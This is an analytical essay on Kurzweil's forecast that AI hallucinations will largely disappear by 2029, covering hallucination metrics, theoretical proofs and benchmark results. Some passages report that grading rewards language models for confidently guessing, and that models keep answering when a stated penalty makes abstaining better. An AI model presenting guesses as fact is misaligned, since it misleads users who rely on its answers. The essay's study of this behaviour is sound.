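# Kurzweil's prediction that AI hallucinations will largely disappear by 2029, and what would have to change for it to come true

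## What Kurzweil predicted and how a hallucination is counted

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who has worked on artificial intelligence since 1962 and is principal researcher and AI visionary at Google. He is best known for predicting that AI will reach human level in 2029 and that people will merge with it in 2045. He also expects hallucinations to disappear by 2029, or at least to become rare enough not to matter for most purposes. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn to produce text by predicting it, and their output sometimes includes false or unsupported statements presented as fact. Researchers call these statements hallucinations.

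Whether Kurzweil's prediction comes true depends a good deal on what he meant and how hallucinations are counted. Two common ways of scoring the same hundred answers can give hallucination rates of 5% and 100%.

### What he said, and where the date comes from

At a technology congress in Barcelona in March 2025, Kurzweil said that hallucinations "are still there, but are becoming much less frequent". He said AI had become much more reliable than a year or two before, and he expected this to continue. The transcript is in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), a collection of his talks and interviews on the website LifeArchitect.ai.

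Kurzweil said in Barcelona that hallucinations would decline, but he gave no date. The 2029 deadline is an inference from his forecast, at the start of the same talk, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across the board, will arrive by that year. He came close to giving a date for hallucinations in an August 2023 interview for the AI for Good Summit in Geneva, where he said that the models of 2029 would not make "stupid mistakes" such as miscounting the letter E in a sentence. That remark supports the deadline only loosely, because a model could stop miscounting letters and still invent court cases.

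How far the inference holds depends on what "human level" means. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), Kurzweil gives a definition he calls "pretty comprehensive", under which an AGI can do what an expert in every field can do, all at once. He gave a looser definition in Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), where AGI is a computer that can do anything a human can. On the stricter definition, an AI that made up references more often than a good librarian, or drug doses more often than a good pharmacist, would not qualify. But librarians and pharmacists also make mistakes, so the most the 2029 forecast supports is an error rate as low as an expert's, which is still above zero.

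Kurzweil also ties 2029 to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and with people and tries to tell them apart. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he describes a demanding version that lasts several hours, with a judge who knows what computers can and can't do. Passing it would reveal little about hallucination, so the relevant comparison here is with experts. The people in the test misremember things too, and in his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer* Kurzweil expects that a machine will have to hide some of its abilities to pass.

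In June 2026 Kurzweil named robotics and an understanding of physics as two gaps that AI still had to close before 2029. He did not list hallucination, but that is weak evidence of his view, since he may consider the problem nearly solved or may just not have had it in mind. He also said that language models had been effective for only about six months, whereas in a 2024 TED talk, *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, he had said that they began to work two years before the talk. His standard for a working model seems to have risen in between, which makes it harder to guess what he would accept as success in 2029.

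### From computation to reliability

Kurzweil's case for 2029 starts with a graph of how many calculations per second a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation, which he has tracked for some 45 years. A dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second on Konrad Zuse's relay computer in 1939 and half a trillion on a new Nvidia chip in 2024. He puts the increase at 75 quadrillion-fold, which works out to about 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every eighteen months. *The Singularity is Nearer* gives the current doubling time as about sixteen months. Kurzweil expects the trend to continue because each advance in computing makes the next one easier to design, which he calls the law of accelerating returns.

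Kurzweil then infers capability from computation. He told the TED audience that in 1999 he guessed AGI would need about a trillion calculations per second, and that he extended the line on the graph and arrived at 2029. The history of the field partly supports this step. Kurzweil recounts in the book that Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network, already had the idea of stacking many layers of artificial neurons in 1964, but such networks needed more computing power and training data than anyone could supply until the mid-2010s. In the TWiT interview, Kurzweil calls computation "a necessary capability", which seems right.

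Kurzweil's own figures show that a trillion calculations per second is not enough for AI to match human experts. His figure of half a trillion calculations per second per dollar is one doubling short of a trillion. If it doubles every sixteen months, it would reach a trillion in 2025, four years before 2029. Perhaps he meant a trillion for a whole machine rather than per dollar. In that case, computers passed the threshold long ago. The book mentions a 2023 Google Cloud virtual machine that runs about 26 quintillion operations per second, 26 million times the threshold. Kurzweil would probably reply that software has to improve too, since he says progress comes from both hardware and software.

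The last step is from capability to reliability. The computation curve shows calculations per dollar and doesn't measure false statements, so it doesn't support this step. A model with more computation may know more and still make up an answer to every question it can't answer from what it knows.

For this step Kurzweil relies on other kinds of evidence, of uneven quality, including his own experience. In March 2023 he said that he had used language models close to a thousand times and recalled a single mistake, in which a model's answer had described his son Ethan as a Harvard undergraduate, when Ethan went there for an MBA. By the August 2023 interview, also in *Ray Kurzweil*, he had used them "many thousands of times" and said he had never seen anything inaccurate, which left out the mistake he had described in March. That mistake was also easy for him to catch because it was about his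 own child, whereas most of us would miss an error about the mRNA sequences in a vaccine.

He also told Science Friday that large companies face liability if their products do serious harm, and that he thinks they put more effort into avoiding problems than into the new developments themselves. He cites past progress as well. Critics once showed that language models failed at math word problems, and he says this was no longer true within a year. Both are reasons to expect fewer errors, but neither implies a rate of improvement or a date. A company that fears liability can also protect itself with a disclaimer, which costs less than building a better model.

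In the book, Kurzweil writes that a neural network can be well over 90% accurate even if people labelled only 60% of its training examples correctly. His example is the recognition of handwritten digits, where some 8s might be labelled as 4s and some 5s as 8s. If the errors are random and the collection is large enough, they cancel out. This helps explain how a model trained on a great deal of nonsense from the internet can be right as often as it is. But errors cancel out only if they are random and there are many examples of the same thing. A popular misconception survives because it is wrong in the same way every time. If a fact occurs only once in the training text, there are no other examples to cancel out an error in it.

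### Why a model answers when it does not know

Kurzweil gave a longer account of hallucination on The Joe Rogan Experience (*Transcript for #2117*). He said that when the answer to a question is not in the system, the model gives its best answer anyway, which isn't very good. This is a fair short description, and models behave this way because of how developers train them.

At a London conference, Raza Habib, founder of the start-up Humanloop, listed the stages of training a language model as pretraining, fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (Fortune, 2024). In pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text, and at each point it gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. The training program adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. To write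 an answer, the model predicts the next piece in the same way, picks a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats.

This process never checks whether a sentence is true. A true sentence and a false one get the same score if they are equally predictable. Grammar, tone and the usual shape of a biography recur in millions of documents, so the model learns them almost perfectly, which is why its writing is fluent. But the degree that one particular man took at Harvard may appear in only a few documents or in none. The model still has to put something after "went to Harvard as", and "an undergraduate" is a likely continuation.

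In fine-tuning, a later stage of training, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, people or another model standing in for them score its answers, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Developers can use both stages to teach a model to say "I don't know", but they can also unintentionally teach it to guess. If a guess has some chance of full marks and an admission of ignorance has none, guessing earns a higher score on average. Theorists have since expressed this mathematically.

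Kurzweil's remedies match this picture quite well. On The Joe Rogan Experience, he proposed giving models more information and more capacity to memorise it, and getting them to recognise when they do not know something. He also proposed checking their answers against search engines, which he considers much more accurate. He put most weight on memory. When Rogan asked whether data and storage were holding the field back, Kurzweil agreed and said the effort to get rid of hallucinations would go into those areas.

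Memory is the only one of Kurzweil's remedies that cheaper computing plausibly delivers. When asked in the same conversation about parts of the universe that nobody has explored, Kurzweil said that a model would just come up with an answer, and that it would likely be wrong. More memory can't supply a fact that nobody has recorded, or one that changed this morning. For such questions, a model has to look up the answer or decline to give one.

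### Factual errors and faithfulness errors

"Hallucination" can mean either a factual error, which is a false statement about the world, or a faithfulness error, which is a statement unsupported by the document the model was told to use.

In one paragraph of the machine-made transcript of Kurzweil's 2025 TWiT interview, he appears to say that AI will match experts in every field "by 2020". He evidently said 2029, the year TWiT gives in its own summary of the interview. Suppose a user pastes only the faulty paragraph into a chatbot and asks when Kurzweil expects AGI. A tester who checks answers against the pasted text will accept "2020", which is false, and reject "2029", which is true. A tester who checks them against what Kurzweil said will do the opposite. Both will reject "2027".

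The distinction matters for his remedies because search can replace one kind of error with another. A model that answers from search results can rely less on its memory, so it should invent fewer facts. But its answer now depends on the documents being correct and on the model reporting them faithfully. A test that counts only one kind of error won't show that the other has replaced it.

Kurzweil uses "hallucination" in the factual sense. In August 2023 he described hallucinations as "inaccurate data", and on Rogan's podcast he described a model filling a gap in its knowledge. Neither description covers a botched summary of a contract that the user supplied, though that kind of error may matter most to a lawyer or doctor who works from files.

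### One hundred questions, two rates

Suppose two models take the same closed-book test of 100 questions, answering from what they learned in training, without search or documents. Each may decline to answer any question.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 38 | 5 |
| Declined | 2 | 45 |
| Error rate (wrong answers out of all 100 questions) | 38% | 5% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong answers out of those not answered correctly) | 95% | 10% |

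The error rate is the share of all questions that a model answers falsely. The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a false answer instead of declining. Model A failed on 40 questions and gave false answers to 38 of them, so its hallucination rate is 95%. Model B failed on 50 and gave false answers to 5, so its rate is 10%. A headline that reads "AI hallucinates 95% of the time" could describe model A, even though that model answers most questions correctly.

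The two rates can differ widely. A model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong ones and no refusals has an error rate of 5% and a hallucination rate of 100%. They can also change differently over time. If a successor to model A gets 80 right and 19 wrong and declines once, its error rate has halved, while its hallucination rate is still 95%. That is rapid progress towards Kurzweil's forecast by the first measure and none by the second. A model that declines every question scores a perfect zero on both, so neither rate is meaningful without the share of right answers.

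Which model is better depends on how bad a mistake is. A scores higher on an ordinary exam, 60 to 50. But suppose each wrong answer carries a penalty and declining to answer carries none. A has 10 more right answers than B and 33 more wrong ones, so B scores higher once the penalty exceeds 10/33, or about 30%, of the credit for a right answer. A is good enough for party trivia, but nearly everyone would choose B for drug doses.

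Short questions with one answer are also the easy case. People ask models for reports, summaries and travel plans, which can contain dozens of separate claims. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a 50-claim answer has about a 39% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99^50). For 100 claims, the chance is about 63%. To reduce the chance for a 50-claim answer to 1%, a model would need to get only about one claim in 5,000 wrong.

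Real errors are not independent. A model that has confused two people with the same name will get a run of claims wrong together. At the same average error rate per claim, this clustering leaves more answers free of errors, so the 39% is only a rough guide. Even so, a low error rate per claim can mean a high chance of at least one error in a document.

### What "largely disappear" could mean

Taken literally, a world without hallucinations is one in which no model ever presents a falsehood as fact, so a single counterexample would refute the claim. Kurzweil doesn't seem to hold this view, since he expects hallucinations to become "much less frequent". In August 2023 he said that with hundreds of millions of people using these systems, a model would sometimes say something inaccurate and the error would spread virally, a problem he called "manageable". Simple arithmetic supports him, because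 even one wrong answer in a million would produce 100 wrong answers a day across 100 million daily answers. The strict reading is still useful because it is the one that mathematical arguments about language models address.

*Few errors per answer.* This reading is closest to what he said in Barcelona, and it fits his definition of AGI, since an expert's report may contain one mistake but not a dozen. Testing it requires a threshold and error rates measured over time on questions of constant difficulty. The threshold is a matter of choice. It could be the error rate of a careful professional in the same field, or one error in 5,000 claims, which would leave 99% of long answers free of errors. A model could meet the threshold on everyday questions in 2029 but miss it badly on obscure ones.

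"Largely disappear" could mean that *few errors reach the user unmarked*. A model can still get things wrong, as long as it declines to answer, attaches a warning to the doubtful claim, or passes its draft through a check that catches the mistake before anyone relies on it. Model B does far better than model A by this standard, although it knows less. Two of Kurzweil's remedies, the search check and the ability to say "I don't know", work this way, and neither requires a model that knows everything. The warnings have to be selective, because a chatbot that prints "this may contain errors" under every reply marks all its errors but doesn't help the user find them. The user needs calibration, a match between how confident the model is and how often it is right, so that claims without a warning can safely be left unchecked.

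## What the mathematics says about whether errors can be eliminated

A proof that language models must produce falsehoods would refute the strictest reading of Kurzweil's prediction, that no model will ever present a false statement as fact. Since 2023, several groups have published proofs that appear to show this. Some quantify how often a model errs, while others show only that there is at least one question it gets wrong.

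*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contains the result most relevant to the prediction. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, when they wrote it. They argue that pretraining produces false statements even if the training text contains none, and that later training fails to remove them because developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing.

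### Producing a true answer and recognising one

Producing a valid answer is in a sense harder than recognising one, because a model that produces it has to favour it over the invalid alternatives. Kalai and colleagues make this exact by turning a language model into a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes. Take all the plausible answers to a question and divide them into V valid ones, which include "I don't know", and E errors. Then set a test in which half the items are answers from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. An answer counts as "valid" if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/E, and as "invalid" otherwise. The share of items that the model sorts wrongly is its misclassification rate, and the theorem ties this to its error rate:

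error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the answers above the threshold and the total frequency of those answers in the text it is learning to imitate.

The proof treats the two kinds of mistake on the test separately. The first kind is a false answer that the model rates above the threshold. Each such answer makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/E, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The second kind is a true answer that the model rates at or below the threshold. A calibrated model must generate low-rated answers about as often as they appear in real text. The true ones have a combined probability of at most V/E, because there are V of them and each has a probability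 of at most 1/E. The remaining probability of low-rated answers goes to false ones.

Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person whose birthday is not in the training text. Ignoring leap years, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as invalid. Half the dates in the test are correct, so it misclassifies 50% of them. Here δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 100% − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

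A model that answers "I don't know" every time makes no errors. That answer never occurs in training text where people state the date, so δ rises to 1 and the inequality allows an error rate of zero. An error-free model is therefore possible, but its output can't have the same statistics as the text it learned from.

Pretraining pushes a model towards those statistics. If the model gave its above-threshold answers too little probability overall, scaling up all their probabilities slightly would improve its predictions, and training is a search for such improvements. So δ should end up small. This is consistent with OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, in which the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning.

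A model can be calibrated in this sense and still mislead the user. The model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, since each date is right that often, but it then prints one date with no sign of doubt. To avoid this, it would have to decline to answer when its confidence is low. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration", and their theorem doesn't rule it out.

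### Facts that appear only once

The minimum error rate depends on how many facts the model cannot work out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a way to estimate this from the training data. It considers arbitrary facts that follow from no rule, such as what a certain person ate for lunch last Tuesday and where, and applies an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a large sample occur exactly once, the next item has about a one in five chance of being new. The sample nearly missed the items that occur once, so they indicate how much it missed entirely.

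A calibrated model must make statements about facts missing from its training data roughly as often as real text does, and it has no basis for getting them right. Kalai and Vempala proved that its rate of false statements is therefore at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration and two corrections that are usually small. If half of all posts about lunches describe a lunch mentioned nowhere else, about half of what a calibrated model writes about lunches will be false.

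That first theorem covered models that write without a prompt and never abstain. The 2025 paper adds prompts and "I don't know" answers, and derives the bound from the link to classification. With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that answer a question answered nowhere else in the training data. Suppose the data contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20% of them give a birthday stated nowhere else. The second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so a calibrated model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With a million statements, the third term grows to 12 points and the minimum error rate falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues show that the bound is close to the best possible, since with 100 million statements some calibrated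 model would get no more than about 20.1% wrong.

The floor is high for some kinds of fact and absent for others. Training text repeats the capitals of countries many times, so s is close to zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. Arithmetic has no floor either, because a model can learn the rule. Miscounted letters, Kurzweil's example of a "stupid mistake", also have a fixable cause. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to a poor model, one that handles text in chunks of several letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

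Invented references are harder to explain. Authors, journals and libraries all list the same publications, so few titles should appear only once. Kalai and Vempala therefore saw no statistical reason for models to make up references, yet models did. They suggest that limited capacity may be one cause, since a model has to fit titles into its connections along with everything else it learns. As a remedy, they point to looking facts up in a database.

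More memory, the remedy Kurzweil emphasized most, should therefore help with references but do little for one-off facts. More training data helps less than one might expect, because it adds new one-off facts along with second mentions of old ones. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows.

Experiments give the bound some support. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that hallucination, one-off facts and miscalibration are related as the theorem predicts, though the size of the effect varied widely with the model and the data. When they deliberately miscalibrated a model by concentrating its probability on facts it had learned well, it hallucinated less.

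These results apply to a model straight out of pretraining that answers from memory. They assume that users ask about obscure people as often as the training text mentions them, which nobody has shown. Later training can raise δ, which lowers the floor. Despite the title of their 2023 paper, Kalai and Vempala wrote that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

### When guessing pays

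The 2025 paper's second argument is that, even if later training can remove these errors, they persist because tests reward guessing. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model's confidence is above zero. A developer who picks the model with the highest score will therefore tend to pick one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

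They propose to charge for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, abstaining 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has a probability c of being right can expect to score

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers. This is above zero when c(1 − t) is greater than (1 − c)t. Subtracting the common term −ct from both sides leaves c > t, so answering pays only if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, for t = 0.75 it is 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 version misprints the middle one as 2.) The expected scores for three levels of confidence are:

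| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer under the first two penalties and abstain under the third. Teachers have long used penalties like these, and some versions of the American SAT had them. Kalai and colleagues add a requirement that the question itself state the penalty, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise. They also want penalties in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little effect if every other test rewards guessing.

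Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested this on four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper that *Nature* published in April 2026. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions, first in the ordinary way and then with a safeguard in which it answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced their accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, where the model was told to pick the better of its two answers rather than abstain.

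The same experiment showed a weakness in the remedy. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question. They answered too often even though they had been given the penalty for an error. The formula works only if a model can estimate fairly well how likely it is to be right. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 95% when it is actually 70% will answer at a penalty of 9 and lose an average of 2 points per question.

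The mathematics of the exam argument is trivial, as Kalai and colleagues say themselves. The argument depends on the empirical claim that benchmark scores drive how companies build models. This is plausible, but a company could train and choose its models by a different measure, for example by using the penalty formula as the reward. The argument therefore identifies a bad incentive that developers could remove well before 2029, and sets no limit on what models can do.

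### Proofs that some error must exist

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the bolder claim that no design or training can eliminate hallucination from language models. It uses computability theory, the study of which problems a computer program can solve at all. The proof assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer, which some program could compute, and that a model hallucinates if it gets even one question wrong.

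Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and all the questions. They then define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. To get infinitely many errors, they make the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all models up to that number. The correct answer to question 100, for example, differs from the answers of the first 100 models. Model 7 is then wrong on question 7 and every question after it.

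The world in that last step, where a model gets every question wrong from the seventh onwards, is clearly not the one we live in. The theorem shows that for any model there is *some* possible set of truths on which it fails, and the proof builds those truths by contradicting the model's answers. Real people's birthdays don't depend on a model's answers. Xu and colleagues argue that their result carries over because the formal world is part of the real one, but this doesn't show that anybody asks the questions on which the model fails. They acknowledge that the theorem gives little insight into probabilities.

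They do name some natural problems that no model with limited running time can solve. One is to list every string of length n over a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100 there are about 10^30 such strings, and no existing model could print them all. But a model could easily respond that the list is too long to print, and nobody would call that a hallucination.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) repeats the diagonal argument and adds a theorem about the halting problem, whose correct answers don't depend on the model. The problem is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Any model that answers must therefore be wrong infinitely often. If it were wrong only a finite number of times, someone could store the correct answers to those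 cases in a table, and the model and table together would solve the halting problem, contradicting Turing's proof.

This is a stronger result, since programmers do ask whether a piece of code will finish. But the theorem allows the model only two answers, "stops" and "doesn't stop". The conclusion fails if the model can also answer "I don't know". A system could run the program for a minute, answer "stops" if the program has finished by then, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It would never be wrong, though it would leave many questions unanswered.

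Mohsin and colleagues also argue from limits on memory and data. They point out that a model of finite size can't store every possible set of facts. That is true, but such a model may still be able to store the facts people ask about, or look them up. According to their theorem on data, learning m unrelated yes-or-no facts with an error rate of at most ε takes on the order of (m/ε²) × ln(m/δ) examples, where δ is now the accepted risk of failure. The proof seems to show only that this many examples are sufficient, though the paper presents them as necessary. If each example states one fact correctly and all the facts are equally common, about m × ln(m/δ) examples are enough for a model that simply memorises to learn them all. For a million facts and a 1% risk of failure, that is 18 million examples. With ε at 1%, the theorem's formula gives a figure ten thousand times larger.

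### What happens if a model may abstain or search

Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, so it can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it says "I don't know" to everything else. In their view, hallucination is inevitable "only for base models", meaning models that have only been pretrained. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the same point and adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because nobody could find the answers to some real questions.

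Xu and colleagues largely concede the point about abstention. They write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions before answering one. But once it answers a question outside its training data, it will be wrong in some possible world. They also call their main theorem "inapplicable" to models that use search engines, databases or other outside sources, because these give the model information about the truth that the proof doesn't account for. Mohsin and colleagues think that retrieval can reduce errors in particular domains but can't eliminate them everywhere. They must be right about the halting problem, since no database could hold all the answers.

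Search doesn't fix the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing useful, a model trained under right-or-wrong grading still gains by making something up.

So the replies show that a system can avoid errors entirely, but their examples are not very useful assistants. A database with a calculator, for instance, can't summarise a contract or plan a trip. The practical question is how much a system can answer while keeping its errors rare.

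### Errors that are possible but rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem of Xu and colleagues and prove that it is compatible with an error rate as close to zero as anyone wants. This is possible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly is wrong on infinitely many others, but users get a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

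Suzuki and colleagues' theorem holds whatever the correct answers are and however often people ask each question, provided that the training examples are correct, resemble the questions users will ask, and are numerous enough. The proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer it has seen, repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again, and otherwise returns a blank. They don't suggest building this program, and they say it can need a huge amount of data. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10^28 strings of just 20 characters. They also show that without further assumptions about language, no method could do much better in the worst case.

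This result answers the diagonal argument and shows that if models make many errors in practice, the cause must lie in their data or algorithms. But like the diagonal argument, it only establishes what exists in principle. It gives no reason to expect low error rates from any training set a company could collect.

A theorem from 2026 appears to support the opposite conclusion. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) argue that innovation makes hallucination unavoidable in Kalai and Vempala's framework. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement outside its training data. If at most one in a million of the statements the model hasn't seen are true, then with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of what it produces outside its training data is false. This result doesn't depend on calibration or the size of the training set, so more data alone can't eliminate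 hallucination in a model that continues to innovate.

The figure is so extreme because Das and Srivastava assume, following Kalai and Vempala, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data. This assumption is about right for strangers' birthdays but plainly wrong for sums, since a program that has learned to add can correctly total two numbers that nobody has added before. The framework does not account for reasoning from known facts to new ones, which is much of what people want from a model.

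Das and Srivastava tested the link on very simple models that predict each word from the one to six words before it, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. As the share of output that was new rose, the share of that new text that judges rejected rose closely with it. But the judges decided whether a text could be a review, which has little to do with whether it is true. Das and Srivastava also say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for modern language models, and they suggest that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucination even while innovation continues.

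The results from 2025 and 2026 are more consistent than their titles suggest. The rote learner of Suzuki and colleagues outputs only statements from its training data or a blank, so it is the kind of model that Das and Srivastava exempt. A model that produces new statements needs some way to tell true ones from false ones, such as a rule it has learned, a document it can consult, or feedback. The theorems that establish a minimum error rate all assume that the model has no way to do this.

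### Which readings the theorems rule out

The strict reading fails for any system that has to answer every question, because of the halting problem. It also fails for most language models, for a much simpler reason. As Kalai and Vempala mention in passing, these models give every possible string of words some probability, so they will eventually produce a false one. Only a system that declines most questions avoids both problems, and that isn't what Kurzweil has in mind.

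No theorem rules out AI that makes few errors per answer. The closest obstacle is the lower bound on errors about facts seen only once in training. It means that a model will keep making up the birthdays of obscure people if it answers from memory, never declines, and keeps the calibration it acquired in pretraining. A developer can change any of those three conditions. The bound also doesn't cover subjects where the training text repeats the facts or where rules apply, and those probably account for a large part of what people ask.

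The remaining reading, in which few errors reach the user unmarked, is the one the mathematics leaves most open, because nearly every theorem here allows a model to avoid errors by abstaining. But this requires the model to judge its own confidence precisely. To keep errors below one in 5,000 claims by penalties alone, a grader would set the confidence threshold t at 0.9998 and deduct 4,999 points for each wrong answer. Under that rule, a model that is 99.9% sure should abstain, so it would have to be able to tell 99.9% from 99.98%. Nobody has proved that a model can't learn to do this, and none of the theorems gives a date by which one will.

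## How error rates on factual questions have changed

The case for 2029 therefore depends on how fast measured error rates are falling. The simplest measurements are closed-book tests with thousands of short factual questions. Scores on these tests have improved a great deal since 2024, partly because models store more facts and partly because they guess less when they lack the answer. Only the increase in stored facts plausibly follows from cheaper computing, the basis of Kurzweil's date.

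### SimpleQA

In October 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that shouldn't change over time. Jason Wei and colleagues built it by having people write questions and keeping only those that a second person, working independently, answered the same way. The question writers also looked at four answers from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to start again unless at least one was wrong. This made SimpleQA hard for GPT-4 by design, so error rates on it are much higher than in ordinary use.

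In the first round, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, got 38% of the questions right and 61% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% right, but because it declined 35%, it got only 36% wrong. GPT-4o was more accurate but had a much higher hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Its rate was 98%, compared with 51% for Claude.

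Accuracy then rose quickly. GPT-4.5 got 62.5% right in February 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro got 71% in the penalty experiment by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, which used the same 4,326 questions. Errors also fell without any gain in knowledge. OpenAI's 2025 summary of the theory for general readers compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer 52%.

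### How AA-Omniscience works

Much of SimpleQA is trivia. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark meant to test knowledge that people use at work. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities.

An agent built on a language model wrote the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources, then revised or removed the faulty ones. The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because answering it takes familiarity with one web page, not knowledge of Python. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert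 could answer. They tested the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult.

A second language model grades the answers as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "25" is graded partly correct, "28.0" incorrect, and a reply that the tested model isn't certain is graded not attempted.

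The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. In Kalai and colleagues' scheme, this is a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The instructions don't state the penalty, but they tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than a wrong answer. The hallucination rate is defined as above, except that partly correct answers count as failures but not as wrong answers.

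Each model goes through the questions once. When Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times, the scores had a standard deviation below 0.005. This figure must be on a scale from −1 to 1, because a single question moves the published score by more than 0.005. It is equivalent to less than half a point on the published scale, so chance explains very little of a ten-point difference.

When Artificial Analysis launched its benchmark in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. All the others were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. A low hallucination rate wasn't enough for a good score. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave wrong answers to only 26% of the questions it didn't get right, but it answered just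 16% of all questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, for a net score of −6.

### From November 2025 to December 2026

Artificial Analysis publishes each model's accuracy, net score and hallucination rate, and any one of these can be calculated from the other two. The table's figures for wrong answers and some of its hallucination rates come from this calculation, so rounding may put them off by a few points.

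| Date and version | Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025, v1 | GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
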